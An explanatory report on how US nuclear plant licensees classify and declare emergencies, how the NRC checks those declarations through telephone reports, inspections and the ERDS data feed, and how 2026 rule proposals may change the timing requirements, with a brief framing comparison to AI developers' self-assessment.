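# Who declares a nuclear plant emergency, how the NRC checks the declaration, and what this suggests for AI developers

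## Who declares a nuclear emergency, and the four classes

Every commercial nuclear power plant in the United States runs under a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency responsible for civilian nuclear safety. When something goes wrong at a plant, the company that holds the licence (the licensee) decides whether the event is an emergency and, if so, which of four classes applies, from Unusual Event, the least serious, to General Emergency, the most serious. The NRC, the state and the county do not choose the class. The licensee's formal statement that a class applies is called the declaration.

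Under this arrangement, called self-classification, the party with the most to lose from a declaration decides whether to make one. A declaration sets off calls to federal, state and local officials, and a serious one can lead to the evacuation of towns around the plant. The question of what keeps the licensee's classification accurate now matters outside the nuclear industry too, because companies that develop advanced AI models also decide for themselves whether a model has become capable enough that their own policies, or a law, require them to act.

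### Who does what

*Emergency plans*, section 50.47 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.47), bars the NRC from issuing a first operating licence until it finds reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures "can and will be taken" in a radiological emergency. The NRC assesses the licensee's plan for the site. For state and local governments' plans, it reviews the findings of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which stand in a licensing proceeding unless someone rebuts them.

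Once an event begins, the licensee has to bring the plant back to a safe condition, classify the event, notify the NRC and the state and local authorities, and recommend how to protect people nearby. According to the NRC's *Public Protective Actions During a General Emergency* (2025), an offsite decision-maker such as the governor or an incident commander makes the final decision on whether residents evacuate, take shelter or carry on as normal.

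During an event, the NRC mostly watches, checks and advises. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Incident Response*, its headquarters Operations Center has staff on duty around the clock. In a significant incident, its responders independently assess how severe the event is and evaluate the licensee's recommendations for the public. They also brief other agencies and give states technical advice on request. The NRC Chair can go well beyond the agency's ordinary role and direct the licensee's response on the site.

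The declared class shapes the licensee's recommendation, which informs the governor's decision. A mistake in the declaration therefore affects people who have no way to spot it.

### The four classes

The NRC applies the mildest class, Unusual Event, to events that indicate a potential decline in plant safety but are not expected to release radioactive material that would need a response outside the site. For example, it can be an Unusual Event if the crew cannot shut down the reactor within the time required by the plant's technical specifications, the operating limits attached to its licence, even if nothing has broken. The Arizona Emergency Information Network's *Emergency Classification Levels* (2024), a guide for the public, says that residents are not expected to do anything.

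An Alert means an actual or potential substantial decline in plant safety. Any release should be only a fraction of the Environmental Protection Agency's protective action guides, the projected radiation doses at which the agency recommends a specific step such as evacuation. A break in a main steam line, the large pipe that carries steam towards the turbine, can warrant an Alert. The Arizona Emergency Information Network describes this class as "also a minor problem", which is milder than the NRC's wording but probably right for readers who only want to know whether to leave home.

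A Site Area Emergency involves an actual or likely major failure of the functions that protect the public. Doses could exceed the EPA's guides near the site boundary but should not do so farther out. One example is a plant that has lost both its grid supply and its backup generators, leaving no power for the main pumps that cool the fuel. At this level, the declaration alone can trigger action, since some local plans have officials evacuate schools as a precaution as soon as they hear of it.

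A General Emergency, the top class, covers actual or imminent melting or other substantial damage to the reactor core with a potential loss of containment integrity, or an attack in which the licensee loses physical control of the plant. Radiation doses above the EPA's guides could then reach people well beyond the plant's fence. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants*, a fact sheet from the industry's trade association, reports no General Emergencies since regulators set the criteria after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. American crews have therefore declared one only in exercises, so nobody knows from experience how well plants classify their own emergencies in the most serious cases.

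Many plant problems fall below all four classes. In August 2026, operators at the Saint Lucie plant in Florida shut down a reactor from full power after three control rods, which absorb neutrons and slow the nuclear reaction, dropped into the core. The other systems responded normally, and the licensee classified the event as a non-emergency. WPTV's *Saint Lucie Nuclear Power Plant Unit 1 manually shut down* (2026) credits the NRC with that classification, an easy mistake to make because the licensee's notification is in the NRC's records.

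Some events produce no public notification. In September 2026 a fuel assembly, a bundle of fuel rods, tipped over during work to restart the Palisades reactor in Michigan. The event became public after Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and a long-standing critic of the industry, noticed a post on Reddit. In The National's *Incident at Palisades nuclear reactor under review by NRC* (2026), an NRC spokeswoman said that there had been no release and that the event did not warrant a report to the agency. She added that NRC inspectors had monitored all the fuel handling from the beginning. The lack of a notification may well be right for a tipped assembly, but it leaves outsiders with much less information for checking a licensee's decision not to declare an emergency than they would have for checking a declaration.

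### Emergency action levels

"Substantial decline in plant safety" is too vague for a shift manager to apply easily during an accident, so licensees use emergency action levels (EALs). An EAL is a condition, such as an instrument reading, that the licensee writes down in advance as grounds for declaring a given emergency class.

The NRC's *Emergency Preparedness Significance Determination Process* (2026), a manual for its inspectors, explains how a scheme is organized. Each scheme lists initiating conditions, which are events such as a release of radioactive material. Each initiating condition has one or more EALs, which are signs that the event may be happening. For a release, one EAL might be a reading on a radiation monitor in the plant's exhaust stream, and another might be the result of a laboratory test on a sample from the same stream. If the monitor's threshold is wrong, the crew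 can still reach the right class using the sample, but later.

The choice of indicator affects the speed of a declaration in other ways. When fuel damage is the concern, a falling water level in the reactor vessel gives warning before the core overheats, whereas a radiation monitor in the drywell (the containment space around the vessel in some designs) reacts only once the damage has begun. A scheme will therefore still produce a timely declaration if only its radiation threshold is faulty, but the declaration will probably be late if the water-level threshold is the faulty one.

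The licensee classifies its own emergency, but it does so by comparing plant conditions with emergency action levels (EALs) that it set in advance and that the NRC had the chance to examine. The NRC has also endorsed standard schemes that licensees can adopt, so a company cannot invent a lenient scale during an emergency. The crew still has to judge what is happening in the plant, and it can get this wrong without meaning to conceal anything.

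The inspectors' manual gives two examples. In one, a crew trusts a false signal that a main steam line has broken, although every other indication suggests otherwise, and declares an Alert that the plant's condition does not justify. In the other, a crew misreads a technical specification and completes a required shutdown six hours late. Under the plant's EALs, the crew should have declared an Unusual Event, but nobody noticed the missed deadline until the plant had reached the required state. In both cases the NRC would look first at how the crew ran the plant, because the crew would probably have classified the situation correctly if it had understood the plant's condition.

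### Why the licensee decides

The most practical reason is that the licensee has the instruments. EALs refer to pressures, water levels and radiation readings from the plant's own equipment, and the people who know how that equipment behaves are already in the control room. The NRC's duty officers are at headquarters. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* notes that its regional response centres usually have no staff until an emergency escalates. The federal response assembles largely because the licensee has called, so it would be awkward if the licensee had to wait for that response before calling.

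Speed is another reason for the licensee to make the declaration. The NRC requires a licensee to be able to alert state and local governments within fifteen minutes of declaring an emergency. That figure goes back to a 1975 study of reactor accidents, which assumed that a release could begin as little as thirty minutes after the accident started. A regulator who first had to learn the facts by telephone and then confer with colleagues could use up most of that half hour. But the NRC now doubts the assumption. Its more recent accident studies indicate that more than thirty minutes would pass before a release, and it expects the same of newer reactor designs. This weakens the argument from speed, because a slow accident might leave time for a second opinion before the class becomes final, though whoever gave it would still depend on the licensee's instruments.

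The licensee is legally responsible for what happens on its site and for making the plant safe again, which is another reason for it to choose the emergency class. This makes it clear that the licensee has the duty to act. If the NRC chose the class, an operator could wait for the agency's ruling and later blame the agency for the delay.

Federal rules build the rest of the emergency system on this choice. The fourth of the sixteen planning standards in 10 CFR 50.47(b) requires the licensee to use a standard scheme of emergency classes and action levels, based on measures that include plant systems and radioactive discharges. It also requires state and local plans to call for "reliance on information provided by facility licensees" when officials determine their "minimum initial" response. Officials can do more than the minimum and can change course as they learn more, but for the first steps,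 the rule makes the company that runs the plant their main source of information.

The standard will probably survive the current deregulation. On 1 July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed its most comprehensive revision of reactor licensing in decades, including looser rules for emergency planning. The zone in which authorities prepare for immediate protective action, now about ten miles in radius, could generally shrink to as little as two miles, and for small reactors to the site boundary. The NRC would still treat classification as one of the functions most essential to protecting the public. However, it would no longer require people with no direct responsibility for a licensee's emergency programme to review every part of it, because it says its own oversight now makes those reviews redundant. If the change is adopted, the agency's checks will matter more.

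### Two ways to be wrong

Under-classification means declaring a lower class than conditions warrant, or none at all. Officials who hear "Alert" when the core is melting may leave people in the path of a release, and every minute before the correction reduces the time available to move them.

Over-classification, declaring too high a class, can also hurt people. An evacuation puts hospital patients and the frail elderly at risk, with no benefit if no release follows. In 2020 Thomas McKenna petitioned the NRC to ensure that protective actions in a General Emergency would probably do more good than harm. He argued that dislocation, moving people to another place and keeping them there, might cause more deaths than the radiation would. The Nuclear Energy Institute broadly supported the petition, while the campaign group Beyond Nuclear broadly opposed it. One opposing comment argued that the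 petition would reduce the industry's liability for accidents. The NRC replied that a new rule would not change liability. In July 2025 it agreed to consider McKenna's points in its rulemaking, without endorsing his claim about deaths.

The NRC expects licensees to avoid classifying an emergency too high as well as too low, so they cannot always choose the higher class to be safe. It encourages conservative decisions when the facts are uncertain, but it also treats needless protective action as a failing, and a more serious one if the public had to evacuate.

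Several checks help show whether the licensee declares the right class on time. The licensee must report by telephone to the NRC and to state and local authorities, who can then ask questions. The Emergency Response Data System (ERDS) sends selected plant readings to the NRC once the licensee activates it. Resident inspectors, NRC employees who normally work at a single plant, can look for themselves. Drills and exercises produce a score for how often crews classify simulated accidents correctly and on time. After a real event, NRC inspectors work out which class the crew should have declared and when, and they grade any failing by colour, from Green for the least serious to Red for the most.

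## How the control room classifies an event within fifteen minutes

Appendix E to 10 CFR Part 50, which contains the NRC's detailed requirements for emergency plans, requires a licensee to be able to assess, classify and declare an emergency within fifteen minutes after plant operators have indications that conditions exceed an emergency action level (EAL). The licensee must then be able to notify state and local authorities within fifteen minutes of the declaration. If a crew used both periods in full, the authorities would hear half an hour after the first indications, which could be too late in a fast accident. Appendix E therefore also requires the licensee to declare as soon as possible once it has identified the right class, even if time remains.

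### From the first sign to the telephone call

The first sign may be an alarm, a panel reading, a threat or a call from a worker who has seen smoke. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC ordered licensees to adopt EALs for credible threats, according to its *Enhancements to Emergency Preparedness Regulations* (2011), the rule that created the fifteen-minute requirement for declarations. For a threat, the crew may have no instrument to consult and must judge whether the report is genuine.

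Control room operators check a sign of trouble against other evidence. If one pressure gauge shows a sudden drop, they look at the other gauges on the same system and may send someone to look at the equipment. They report to the shift manager, the senior licensed operator in charge of the plant, who becomes the emergency director.

The shift manager compares the plant's condition with the EALs, which many plants print on a large chart with a column for each emergency class. If the plant meets several EALs at once, the highest class applies. The shift manager then announces the class to the crew and records the time, which ends the first period and starts the second. Another member of the shift usually fills in a standard form, gets the shift manager to approve it, and then calls the state and county. The telephone report to the NRC follows.

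The few people who classify the event are also trying to bring the reactor under control. The NRC's staff guidance *Emergency Planning for Nuclear Power Plants* (NSIR/DPR-ISG-01, 2011) explains that earlier regulations required "adequate" staffing on each shift without clearly defining it, so licensees had some leeway to give emergency duties to people who already had other work. Since 2011, licensees have had to show in a detailed analysis that nobody with an emergency function on shift has other responsibilities that would prevent them from performing it on time. Without that analysis, a fifteen-minute procedure that works well in an office might fail at night because the person who should make the calls is also on the fire brigade.

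After the first declaration, the emergency director keeps comparing plant conditions with the EALs. If the plant reaches a higher class, both fifteen-minute periods apply again.

### Who may decide

The licensee cannot wait for a senior manager to reach the plant, so the planning criteria that the NRC and FEMA published in 1980 call for someone on shift at all times with the authority to begin emergency actions immediately and unilaterally. At most plants this is the shift manager, who needs no permission from the company's executives or the NRC.

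The criteria also bar the person in charge of the emergency from delegating the decision to notify the authorities or to recommend protective actions, and licensees' plans generally treat classification the same way. An engineer or a second senior operator often checks the shift manager's choice of class, and a communicator makes the calls. However, the shift manager remains responsible for the class, so a colleague's disagreement is a reason to recheck the choice but cannot override it.

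At an Alert or a higher class, the licensee calls in more staff to open a technical support centre at the plant, where engineers and managers advise the control room, and an emergency operations facility, which handles much of the contact with outside authorities. The licensee's plan specifies who can take over from the shift manager as emergency director and under what conditions. A senior manager does so after a briefing on the plant's condition, the current class and any calls still to make. At many plants, the technical support centre then takes over classification, and the emergency operations facility takes over notifications and recommendations for the public.

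The emergency plan has to make clear who holds each duty at every moment. Otherwise, two directors could announce different emergency classes, or each could assume that the other had made the declaration. The facilities where senior managers take over commonly need about an hour to open, so in a fast accident the shift manager will probably make the most important declarations before then.

### When the clock starts and stops

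The first period begins when the indications become available to a plant operator, meaning someone trained to judge whether they are valid and to compare them with the EALs. The time the crew spends checking the indications counts toward this period. If an alarm sounds at 10:00 and the crew confirms it at 10:08, the crew should be able to declare by 10:15. If the period began only at confirmation, a crew could postpone the deadline by asking for more readings.

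A worker elsewhere in the plant may see a problem before the control room does. If that worker's job is to report problems, not classify them, the fifteen-minute period starts when the report reaches an operator who can assess it.

Some EALs depend on an analysis, such as a laboratory test of the reactor's cooling water or a calculation of how fast a pipe is leaking. For these, the fifteen minutes start when the result is available. This is reasonable because staff need the result to compare it with the threshold, but it means the time they spend taking and testing a sample doesn't count toward the fifteen minutes. The NRC expects licensees to complete such analyses within a reasonable time, which is a much looser standard.

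Other EALs apply only if a condition lasts for a set time, such as a fire that burns for fifteen minutes. The crew assesses the event during that time, so it does not get another fifteen minutes afterwards. Once the set time has passed, the emergency director should declare the emergency at the first opportunity.

The declaration ends the first period. The crew does not need to have completed the notification form or reached the county by then, because those tasks belong to the second period.

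### A fire alarm at two in the morning

The Nuclear Energy Institute's standard set of EALs, NEI 99-01, shows how these rules work together. In the version the NRC endorsed in 2013, a fire in certain important areas of the plant is an Unusual Event if the crew does not put it out within fifteen minutes of detecting it. If the only sign of fire is a single alarm, the crew has thirty minutes to check whether the fire is real, because detectors sometimes fail or react to dust. If the crew cannot find out in that time, it must assume the fire is real.

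Suppose that one smoke detector sounds at 02:00 in a room that houses electrical equipment for the plant's safety systems.

| Time | What happens | Where the classification stands |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | One detector sounds. The crew sees no other sign of fire. | The crew has until 02:30 to establish whether there is a fire. |
| 02:02 | The shift manager sends an operator to the room. Others check nearby detectors and the readings from the equipment. | No EAL applies yet. |
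| 02:09 | The operator reports flames in a cabinet, and the fire brigade sets out. | The report confirms the fire. The brigade has until 02:24 to put it out. |
| 02:16 | The brigade leader expects to have the fire out within a few minutes. | The shift manager finds the matching EAL and holds the declaration. |
| 02:24 | The fire is still burning. | Conditions now exceed the EAL. |
| 02:25 | The shift manager finishes a call with the brigade and declares an Unusual Event. | The first period ends and the second begins. |
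| 02:31 | The communicator reaches the state and county. | The licensee has met the second limit, which would have expired at 02:40. |

Although the plant exceeded the EAL only at 02:24, the shift manager could not have waited until 02:39 to declare the emergency. The crew had already assessed the event while the fire burned, and one minute to finish a call is about the longest delay the guidance allows for.

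Small changes in the facts can change the deadline. If two detectors had sounded at 02:00, the crew would have had to treat the fire as detected immediately and would have had until 02:15 to put it out. If smoke had kept everyone out of the room and nobody could tell whether there was a fire, the shift manager would have had to declare at 02:30. If the operator had found a broken detector and no fire at 02:20, the shift manager would have had nothing to declare.

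The brigade leader might instead have said at 02:14 that the brigade could not put the fire out in time. NEI 99-01 tells the emergency director to declare as soon as the condition seems likely to outlast the limit. NRC staff encourage an early declaration in this situation but do not read the regulation as requiring one.

### Where judgement enters

In the example, the shift manager relied on other people's accounts at nearly every step. The operator had to recognize a fire, and the brigade leader had to estimate how long it would last.

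The crew must first decide whether a reading is valid, because an instrument may have failed or a technician may be testing it. Operators usually compare the reading with one from a second instrument that measures the same thing, or with a related measurement that should also have changed. Believing every alarm would lead the crew to declare emergencies that do not exist, as in the inspectors' manual's example of the false steam line signal, but after many false alarms the crew may dismiss a true one. Because of the fifteen-minute limit, the crew must decide while some doubt remains.

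A condition can be harder to confirm than an instrument reading. Several instruments may show that water is leaving the reactor's cooling system, but not where it is going or how fast. The crew may need to work out the leak rate before it can tell whether the leak exceeds an EAL, and operators who have misunderstood the event may calculate the wrong thing.

The hardest judgement is whether the crew will restore something in time. Under NEI 99-01, a plant that loses all alternating-current power to its emergency equipment for fifteen minutes has a Site Area Emergency. This becomes a General Emergency if the crew is unlikely to restore power within a number of hours that the licensee has set for that plant. The crew can time the fifteen minutes with a clock, but declaring a General Emergency on this basis depends on a forecast by the people repairing the generators. They know the most about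 the repair, but they also have reason to hope it will work. An honest but optimistic estimate could delay the General Emergency declaration, which matters most to people living nearby.

A crew may also fix a problem before it has finished classifying it. NEI 99-01 gives the example of a reactor that fails to shut down automatically and whose backup water supply then fails to start. The plant briefly meets the conditions for a higher class. If an operator follows the procedures and starts the water supply by hand before the emergency director declares an emergency, the crew classifies only the failed shutdown.

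This seems to conflict with Appendix E, which forbids licensees from using the fifteen minutes as a grace period to repair the plant and avoid a declaration. The two are compatible when the repair is an immediate step that the operators would have taken anyway. They conflict if the emergency director knows that the plant exceeds an EAL and delays the declaration to see whether the repair works. These cases can look the same from outside the control room, because in both somebody fixes the problem and no declaration follows. Logs and recordings of the crew's decisions are therefore important evidence of what the director knew and when.

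The emergency director can also use judgement to declare an emergency when no specific EAL fits. NEI 99-01 includes a general EAL for each class, which applies when the director believes that conditions meet that class's definition. These general EALs help cover events that nobody foresaw when writing the chart. They also mean that a director who fails to declare cannot fully excuse the failure by saying that the event was not listed.

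### Why the rule requires a capability

Before 2011, the fifteen-minute limit for declaring an emergency was in NRC guidance, while the limit for notifying state and local authorities was already in the regulations. The NRC added the declaration limit to the regulations as part of a wider review of emergency planning that it had begun after the September 2001 attacks, though it treated the timeliness of declarations as a non-security issue. It published the final rule on 23 November 2011 and gave operating plants until June 2012 to comply with the declaration limit.

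The NRC requires a plant to be able to classify an event within fifteen minutes, but a later declaration is not automatically a violation, because a strict limit could make an accident worse. A shift manager may have to choose between classifying the event at once and directing an action that will keep the core cool. Under a strict limit, the crew might turn to the classification chart when it should be dealing with the reactor. Appendix E therefore lets the licensee put the urgent safety action first, provided that the delay does not deny state and local authorities the opportunity to protect the public.

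According to the NRC's *Emergency Preparedness Frequently Asked Question (EPFAQ)*, inspectors consider a licensee capable if it has documented processes for classification and notification that staff can successfully carry out within fifteen minutes. The NRC added criteria to its inspection procedures so that inspectors would judge this consistently.

That test alone would be weak, because a licensee could have an excellent procedure and still be slow in a real emergency. The duty to declare as soon as possible partly makes up for this, because it applies to the event itself. A crew that identified the right class after four minutes and waited another ten would have broken the rule, even though it declared within fifteen minutes. Delays with a good reason are harder to judge, and the NRC decides afterwards whether to excuse them.

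### What the 2026 proposal would change

The NRC's proposed rule of 1 July 2026 would let any reactor use section 50.160 of the same regulations, a newer set of emergency planning requirements. Only small modular reactors, reactors that do not use ordinary water as a coolant and certain other facilities can use it now. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026), the NRC would keep its basic test of reasonable assurance but remove or revise some detailed requirements that it considers less important to safety. NRC Chairman Ho Nieh described the proposal as offering optional routes, so an existing plant could presumably stay under its present plan and limits.

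A plant that switched to Section 50.160 might no longer have the fifteen-minute limits in its regulations. The section, as the NRC adopted it in 2023, requires an emergency team that can assess and classify malfunctions under the plant's emergency plan and notify the organizations that may have to respond, but it does not include the two fifteen-minute limits in Appendix E. The plant's time limits would then depend largely on what the licensee wrote in its plan and the NRC accepted.

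A longer limit might do no harm at a reactor whose accidents develop over many hours, but at a large existing plant it would remove a clear standard that outsiders can check. Much would also depend on how easily a licensee could lengthen the limit later, since the NRC proposes to give licensees more flexibility to change their emergency plans.

The timetable for the final rules has slipped. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, called for them by 23 November 2026, but Nieh told reporters on 1 July that the Commission would review a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027. The NRC published its proposal in the Federal Register on 16 July and took comments until 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

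The NRC finished some of its other work under the order. It published a final rule on contested licensing hearings on 3 November, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). On the day of the deadline, it published guidance on reactor designs that other federal departments had already authorized, and an environmental finding for a fuel facility, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026). No final version of the July rule appeared in news coverage up to 24 November, so the limits in Appendix E appear to remain in force for existing plants.

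The NRC has also proposed a separate rule that would change how plants report events below the four emergency classes. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026), published in September, lists the rule's main changes, and none of them concerns declaring an emergency. The rule could still affect how much outsiders learn about events that a licensee decides not to declare.

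## What the NRC hears, what it sees on its data feed, and what it can order

A licensee that declares an emergency must call the NRC immediately after notifying state and local authorities, and no later than an hour after the declaration (10 CFR 50.72). If the emergency is classed as an Alert or higher, the licensee must also switch on the Emergency Response Data System (ERDS) within that hour. ERDS sends readings from the plant's computers to the NRC.

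NRC staff can use both the call and the readings to judge whether the licensee has chosen the right emergency class. But the licensee makes the call and starts the data feed, usually because it has already declared an emergency, so both are much better for checking a declared emergency than for catching one the licensee has missed.

### The call to the Operations Center

The call goes to the NRC's Operations Center at headquarters. According to the NRC's *Event Report Guidelines 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73* (2013), each plant has dedicated telephones for this call in the control room and in the two emergency facilities where senior staff gather. If these fail, the licensee can use any other method that gets the report through as soon as practical. The NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual Chapter 4.14 Reportability*, a training text, lists possible backups, including mobile phones,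 satellite phones, and radio links to another site that can pass the message on.

A licensee cannot meet the requirement by sending a fax or telling the NRC's resident inspector. Some plant staff have assumed they didn't need to report an event they had already discussed with the inspector, but under the guidelines such a discussion does not replace a report. An inspector who hears about a problem may not know that nobody has called headquarters, where duty officers can bring in the rest of the agency.

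The headquarters operations officer answers the call. The caller must state which class the licensee has declared, but the officer also wants to know what happened, what caused it, what condition the plant is in and what could go wrong soon. The NRC publishes a worksheet with the questions in their usual order so that callers can prepare. It also advises callers to use the full names of systems, since an outsider may not understand a plant's jargon.

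The officer has to assess independently whether the reactor is safe and likely to stay safe. An assessment made over the telephone depends on the accuracy of the caller's facts. If a caller reports an Alert and mentions that the plant's emergency equipment has had no alternating-current power for twenty minutes, the officer can ask why the licensee has not declared a Site Area Emergency, which the industry's standard scheme calls for after fifteen minutes. But if the crew has misread a water level, the officer will probably hear the wrong level and have no way to tell.

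For this reason, the NRC wants the caller to be someone who understands the event, which puts more pressure on a small night shift. Under the guidelines, officers should not distract the licensee from more important work. Their questions are not reporting requirements, so a crew can reasonably say it will answer later.

The NRC records every conversation with the Operations Center and keeps the recording for one month in case of an inquiry. Callers therefore know that someone may later compare their description of the plant with the emergency class the licensee declared. An investigation that starts more than a month after the call would depend on someone having saved a copy.

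### Why the NRC can wait an hour

The licensee calls the state and county before the NRC because those governments may need time to evacuate people. The NRC says it set the one-hour limit because it needs the information to do its job but does not want to interfere with the operators in the first few critical minutes. Once the licensee has finished its state and county calls, it cannot wait until the hour is nearly over to call the NRC, because the rule says "immediately".

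The duty officer then brings in a regional duty officer and senior managers, who decide how far to mobilize. In a draft revision of its incident response directive, the NRC (2006) gave itself thirty minutes from the first notification to decide. The regional office handles the follow-up to a minor event as routine work. In a major event, the agency fully staffs the Operations Center and the regional response center, the Chairman takes the lead, and the region may send a team to the plant.

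The NRC bases its decision on both the class the licensee declares and its own assessment of the event. It can mobilize even when there is no emergency, such as when a hurricane is heading for a plant. If a licensee declares too low a class, the NRC can still respond as though the event were more serious. This helps the county much less than it helps the agency, because the county may still be acting on the class it heard from the licensee.

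### What the licensee must report next

The first call can be wrong or incomplete, so 10 CFR 50.72 requires further reports during the event. The licensee must immediately tell the NRC if conditions at the plant worsen, the emergency class changes or the emergency ends. It must also report the results of its assessments and whether protective measures are working.

The same list includes plant behaviour that the licensee does not understand. When a crew is puzzled, its report lets NRC engineers help work out what is happening. The requirement does little when a crew is confidently wrong, because that crew sees nothing puzzling to report.

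The licensee must also keep a telephone line open continuously if the NRC asks. The officer can then ask about a pump or a reading without waiting for the next report. Someone at the plant has to stay on the line, and the NRC expects licensees to have enough knowledgeable people on each shift to do this without disturbing the operators.

### When the licensee does not declare

The NRC may still hear about an event that the licensee decides is not an emergency, because the same regulation lists other events that a licensee must report by telephone within one, four or eight hours. For example, the licensee has four hours to report that the protection system has shut down a running reactor, and eight hours to report serious damage to one of the plant's main safety barriers.

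| What the licensee decides | Telephone report to the NRC | Data feed |
|---|---|---|
| Alert, Site Area Emergency or General Emergency | Immediately after the state and local calls, and within one hour of the declaration | As soon as possible, and within one hour of the declaration |
| Unusual Event | Immediately after the state and local calls, and within one hour of the declaration | Not required |
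| Not an emergency, but on the list of reportable events | Within one, four or eight hours, depending on the event | Not required |
| Not an emergency and not on the list | Not required | Not required |

The requirement in the third row makes it harder to hide a missed emergency. Most events serious enough to be an Alert would probably also shut down the reactor or start a safety system, so the licensee would have to report them anyway. The duty officer could then ask whether the event met any emergency action level (EAL). In a fast accident, a call four hours later might still come too late to help anyone nearby.

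The licensee also decides whether an event is on the list. The tipped fuel assembly at Palisades attracted national news coverage but did not require a report. The NRC encourages licensees to report such events voluntarily. A licensee that later concludes it had no duty to report an event can retract its report, but the NRC expects an explanation. The NRC keeps both the report and the retraction in its database, so outsiders with access can still find the event.

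Another regulation, 10 CFR 50.9, covers information that no other rule requires a licensee to report. A licensee that identifies such information as having a significant implication for public health and safety must tell the NRC within two working days. A company might try to avoid this duty by never formally deciding that anything was significant. The NRC anticipated this when it wrote the rule, and said that the steps a licensee takes to evaluate information can show that it considered the information significant. Two working days is far too slow for an emergency, but the rule gives the agency some leverage over a licensee that investigates a problem and doesn't report it.

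If the NRC's separate 2026 proposal on non-emergency events lengthened these deadlines or shortened the list, the agency would have fewer chances to question a decision not to declare.

### How the data feed came about

During the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the NRC got its plant readings by voice over a telephone line. Reading out numbers took too long, and people made too many mistakes. Jolicoeur writes in *Emergency Response Data System (ERDS) Implementation* (1991), the NRC's guidance for the first version of the data feed, that a wrong number could send experts after a problem that did not exist. At worst, the NRC could give state officials bad advice because its data was wrong or old.

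In December 1979 President Carter announced safety measures in response to the Kemeny Commission's report on the accident. In a March 1980 letter to all operating plants, the NRC presented a proposed "Nuclear Data Link" as part of this response. The link would have let headquarters display data from any operating reactor.

In a March 1980 memorandum, an NRC commissioner accepted that the proposed data link could improve the flow of information but worried that it might also shape the NRC's role in an emergency. Staff who could see a reactor's readings might start telling its operators what to do. In November the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's outside technical advisers, raised concerns about several aspects of the proposal in a letter, *Nuclear Data Link* (1980), and recommended more study before the agency committed to a system.

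The NRC first decided that in an emergency it would mainly monitor the licensee, to make sure the licensee gave state and local authorities appropriate recommendations for protecting the public. It then chose the data it needed for that job, and its lawyers concluded that it already had enough legal authority to do it.

Trials followed at the McGuire plant in 1984 and the LaSalle plant in 1985, each with 60 to 70 readings, and at an exercise involving the Zion plant. Jolicoeur reports that NRC teams worked more efficiently, made their assessments sooner, and asked fewer questions about individual readings and more about what the licensee planned to do. These are the agency's impressions of its own project, unsupported by measurements, but they are plausible because nobody had to read out dozens of numbers any more.

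The NRC also surveyed 92 reactors in 1986 to find out what their computers could send. Pressurized-water reactors could supply 92.6 percent of the readings on average, and boiling-water reactors 78.7 percent. No boiling-water reactor could supply all the readings. The NRC decided not to require plants to install new instruments to fill the gaps, so the crew would read out any missing values by telephone.

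Industry raised its worry about control again at an August 1986 House hearing on a bill to create the system. A witness from Duke Power, which ran McGuire, objected that the bill did not clearly rule out NRC intervention in plant operations. The NRC's summary of the exchange accompanies *Testimony of James M. Taylor* (Taylor, 1986), the agency's statement to the hearing.

The NRC's data system was voluntary at first. In *Emergency Response Data System (Generic Letter 89-15)* (1989), the NRC invited the remaining licensees to join and estimated the cost at $20,000 to $50,000 for a reactor that needed no new hardware. For two sites that needed new computer equipment, it estimated about $150,000 for the hardware, plus staff time. It also warned that it was considering a rule in case the voluntary programme fell short.

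The NRC proposed making participation in its data feed mandatory in October 1990. NUBARG (1990), a group of utilities that opposed what it saw as unjustified new requirements on existing plants, answered that a voluntary programme would be better and that the NRC had not yet made the case for a mandate. NUBARG also supported separate comments from NUMARC (1990), the industry's main council on regulation at the time. The NRC went ahead anyway, announcing in an August 1991 news release that every operating power reactor would have to take part except Big Rock Point in Michigan, which could not collect enough data to make the connection useful.

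### What the feed carries

The present system covers four kinds of information: the state of the reactor core and its cooling, conditions inside the containment building, releases of radioactive material, and the weather at the site. The NRC's *Emergency Response Data System* (2022), its current guidance, lists the required readings for each reactor type. For a pressurized-water reactor they include:

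- the temperature where water leaves the core, and the water level in the reactor vessel where the plant can measure it;
- the pressure of the steam generators, where water from the reactor heats a second loop of water to make steam;
- the flow from the emergency cooling pumps;
- the pressure, temperature, hydrogen concentration and radiation level in the containment;
- radiation in the air and water that leave the plant;
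- wind speed and direction.

Once the connection works, the plant sends the NRC a new set of readings every fifteen seconds. Each reading has a timestamp and a label showing whether the plant's computer rated it good or doubtful.

The licensee proposes which instrument will supply each reading. Under NRC guidance, it should measure the flow of emergency cooling water with the instrument closest to the reactor, because water can leave a pump and still escape through a broken pipe on the way. For containment pressure, it should choose a wide-range gauge over a more precise one that covers only normal conditions, because the precise gauge would reach the end of its scale just when the NRC most needed the reading.

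The data goes to the Operations Center, the regional response centres and an NRC training centre. A state can also see it if part of the state is within the plant's ten-mile planning zone and the state has signed an agreement with the NRC. The NRC does not recruit states, but it wants any state that collects data to use the same data as NRC staff. Alemu (2016), in *Emergency Response Data System (ERDS)*, an industry presentation by the NRC's project manager, notes that these agreements do not bind the licensee. If a plant closes permanently, the licensee can end the feed, and the state loses access unless the licensee has separately promised to provide the data.

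### What analysts can check with it

NRC engineers use the readings to judge the reactor's condition and how it is likely to change. A second group estimates how much radiation people could receive and checks the licensee's recommendations for the public against that estimate. Both groups' conclusions are directly relevant to whether the licensee has picked the right emergency class, though neither group's job is to pick one.

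Suppose a licensee has declared a Site Area Emergency, and the data feed shows the water level in the reactor vessel falling, the temperature at the core exit climbing, and radiation in the containment starting to rise. Together, these readings suggest that the fuel is overheating and may already have failed. If containment pressure is also rising, the plant may be close to a General Emergency. An engineer at headquarters can see this without waiting for someone at the plant to recognize the pattern and report it, and can ask the licensee which EALs it has considered.

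The feed can also show that a crew has classified an event too high, for example by declaring an Alert because of a false steam line signal. A real break would normally make steam pressure drop sharply, so if the feed shows steady pressure, the NRC can ask the crew to look again before anyone takes unnecessary action.

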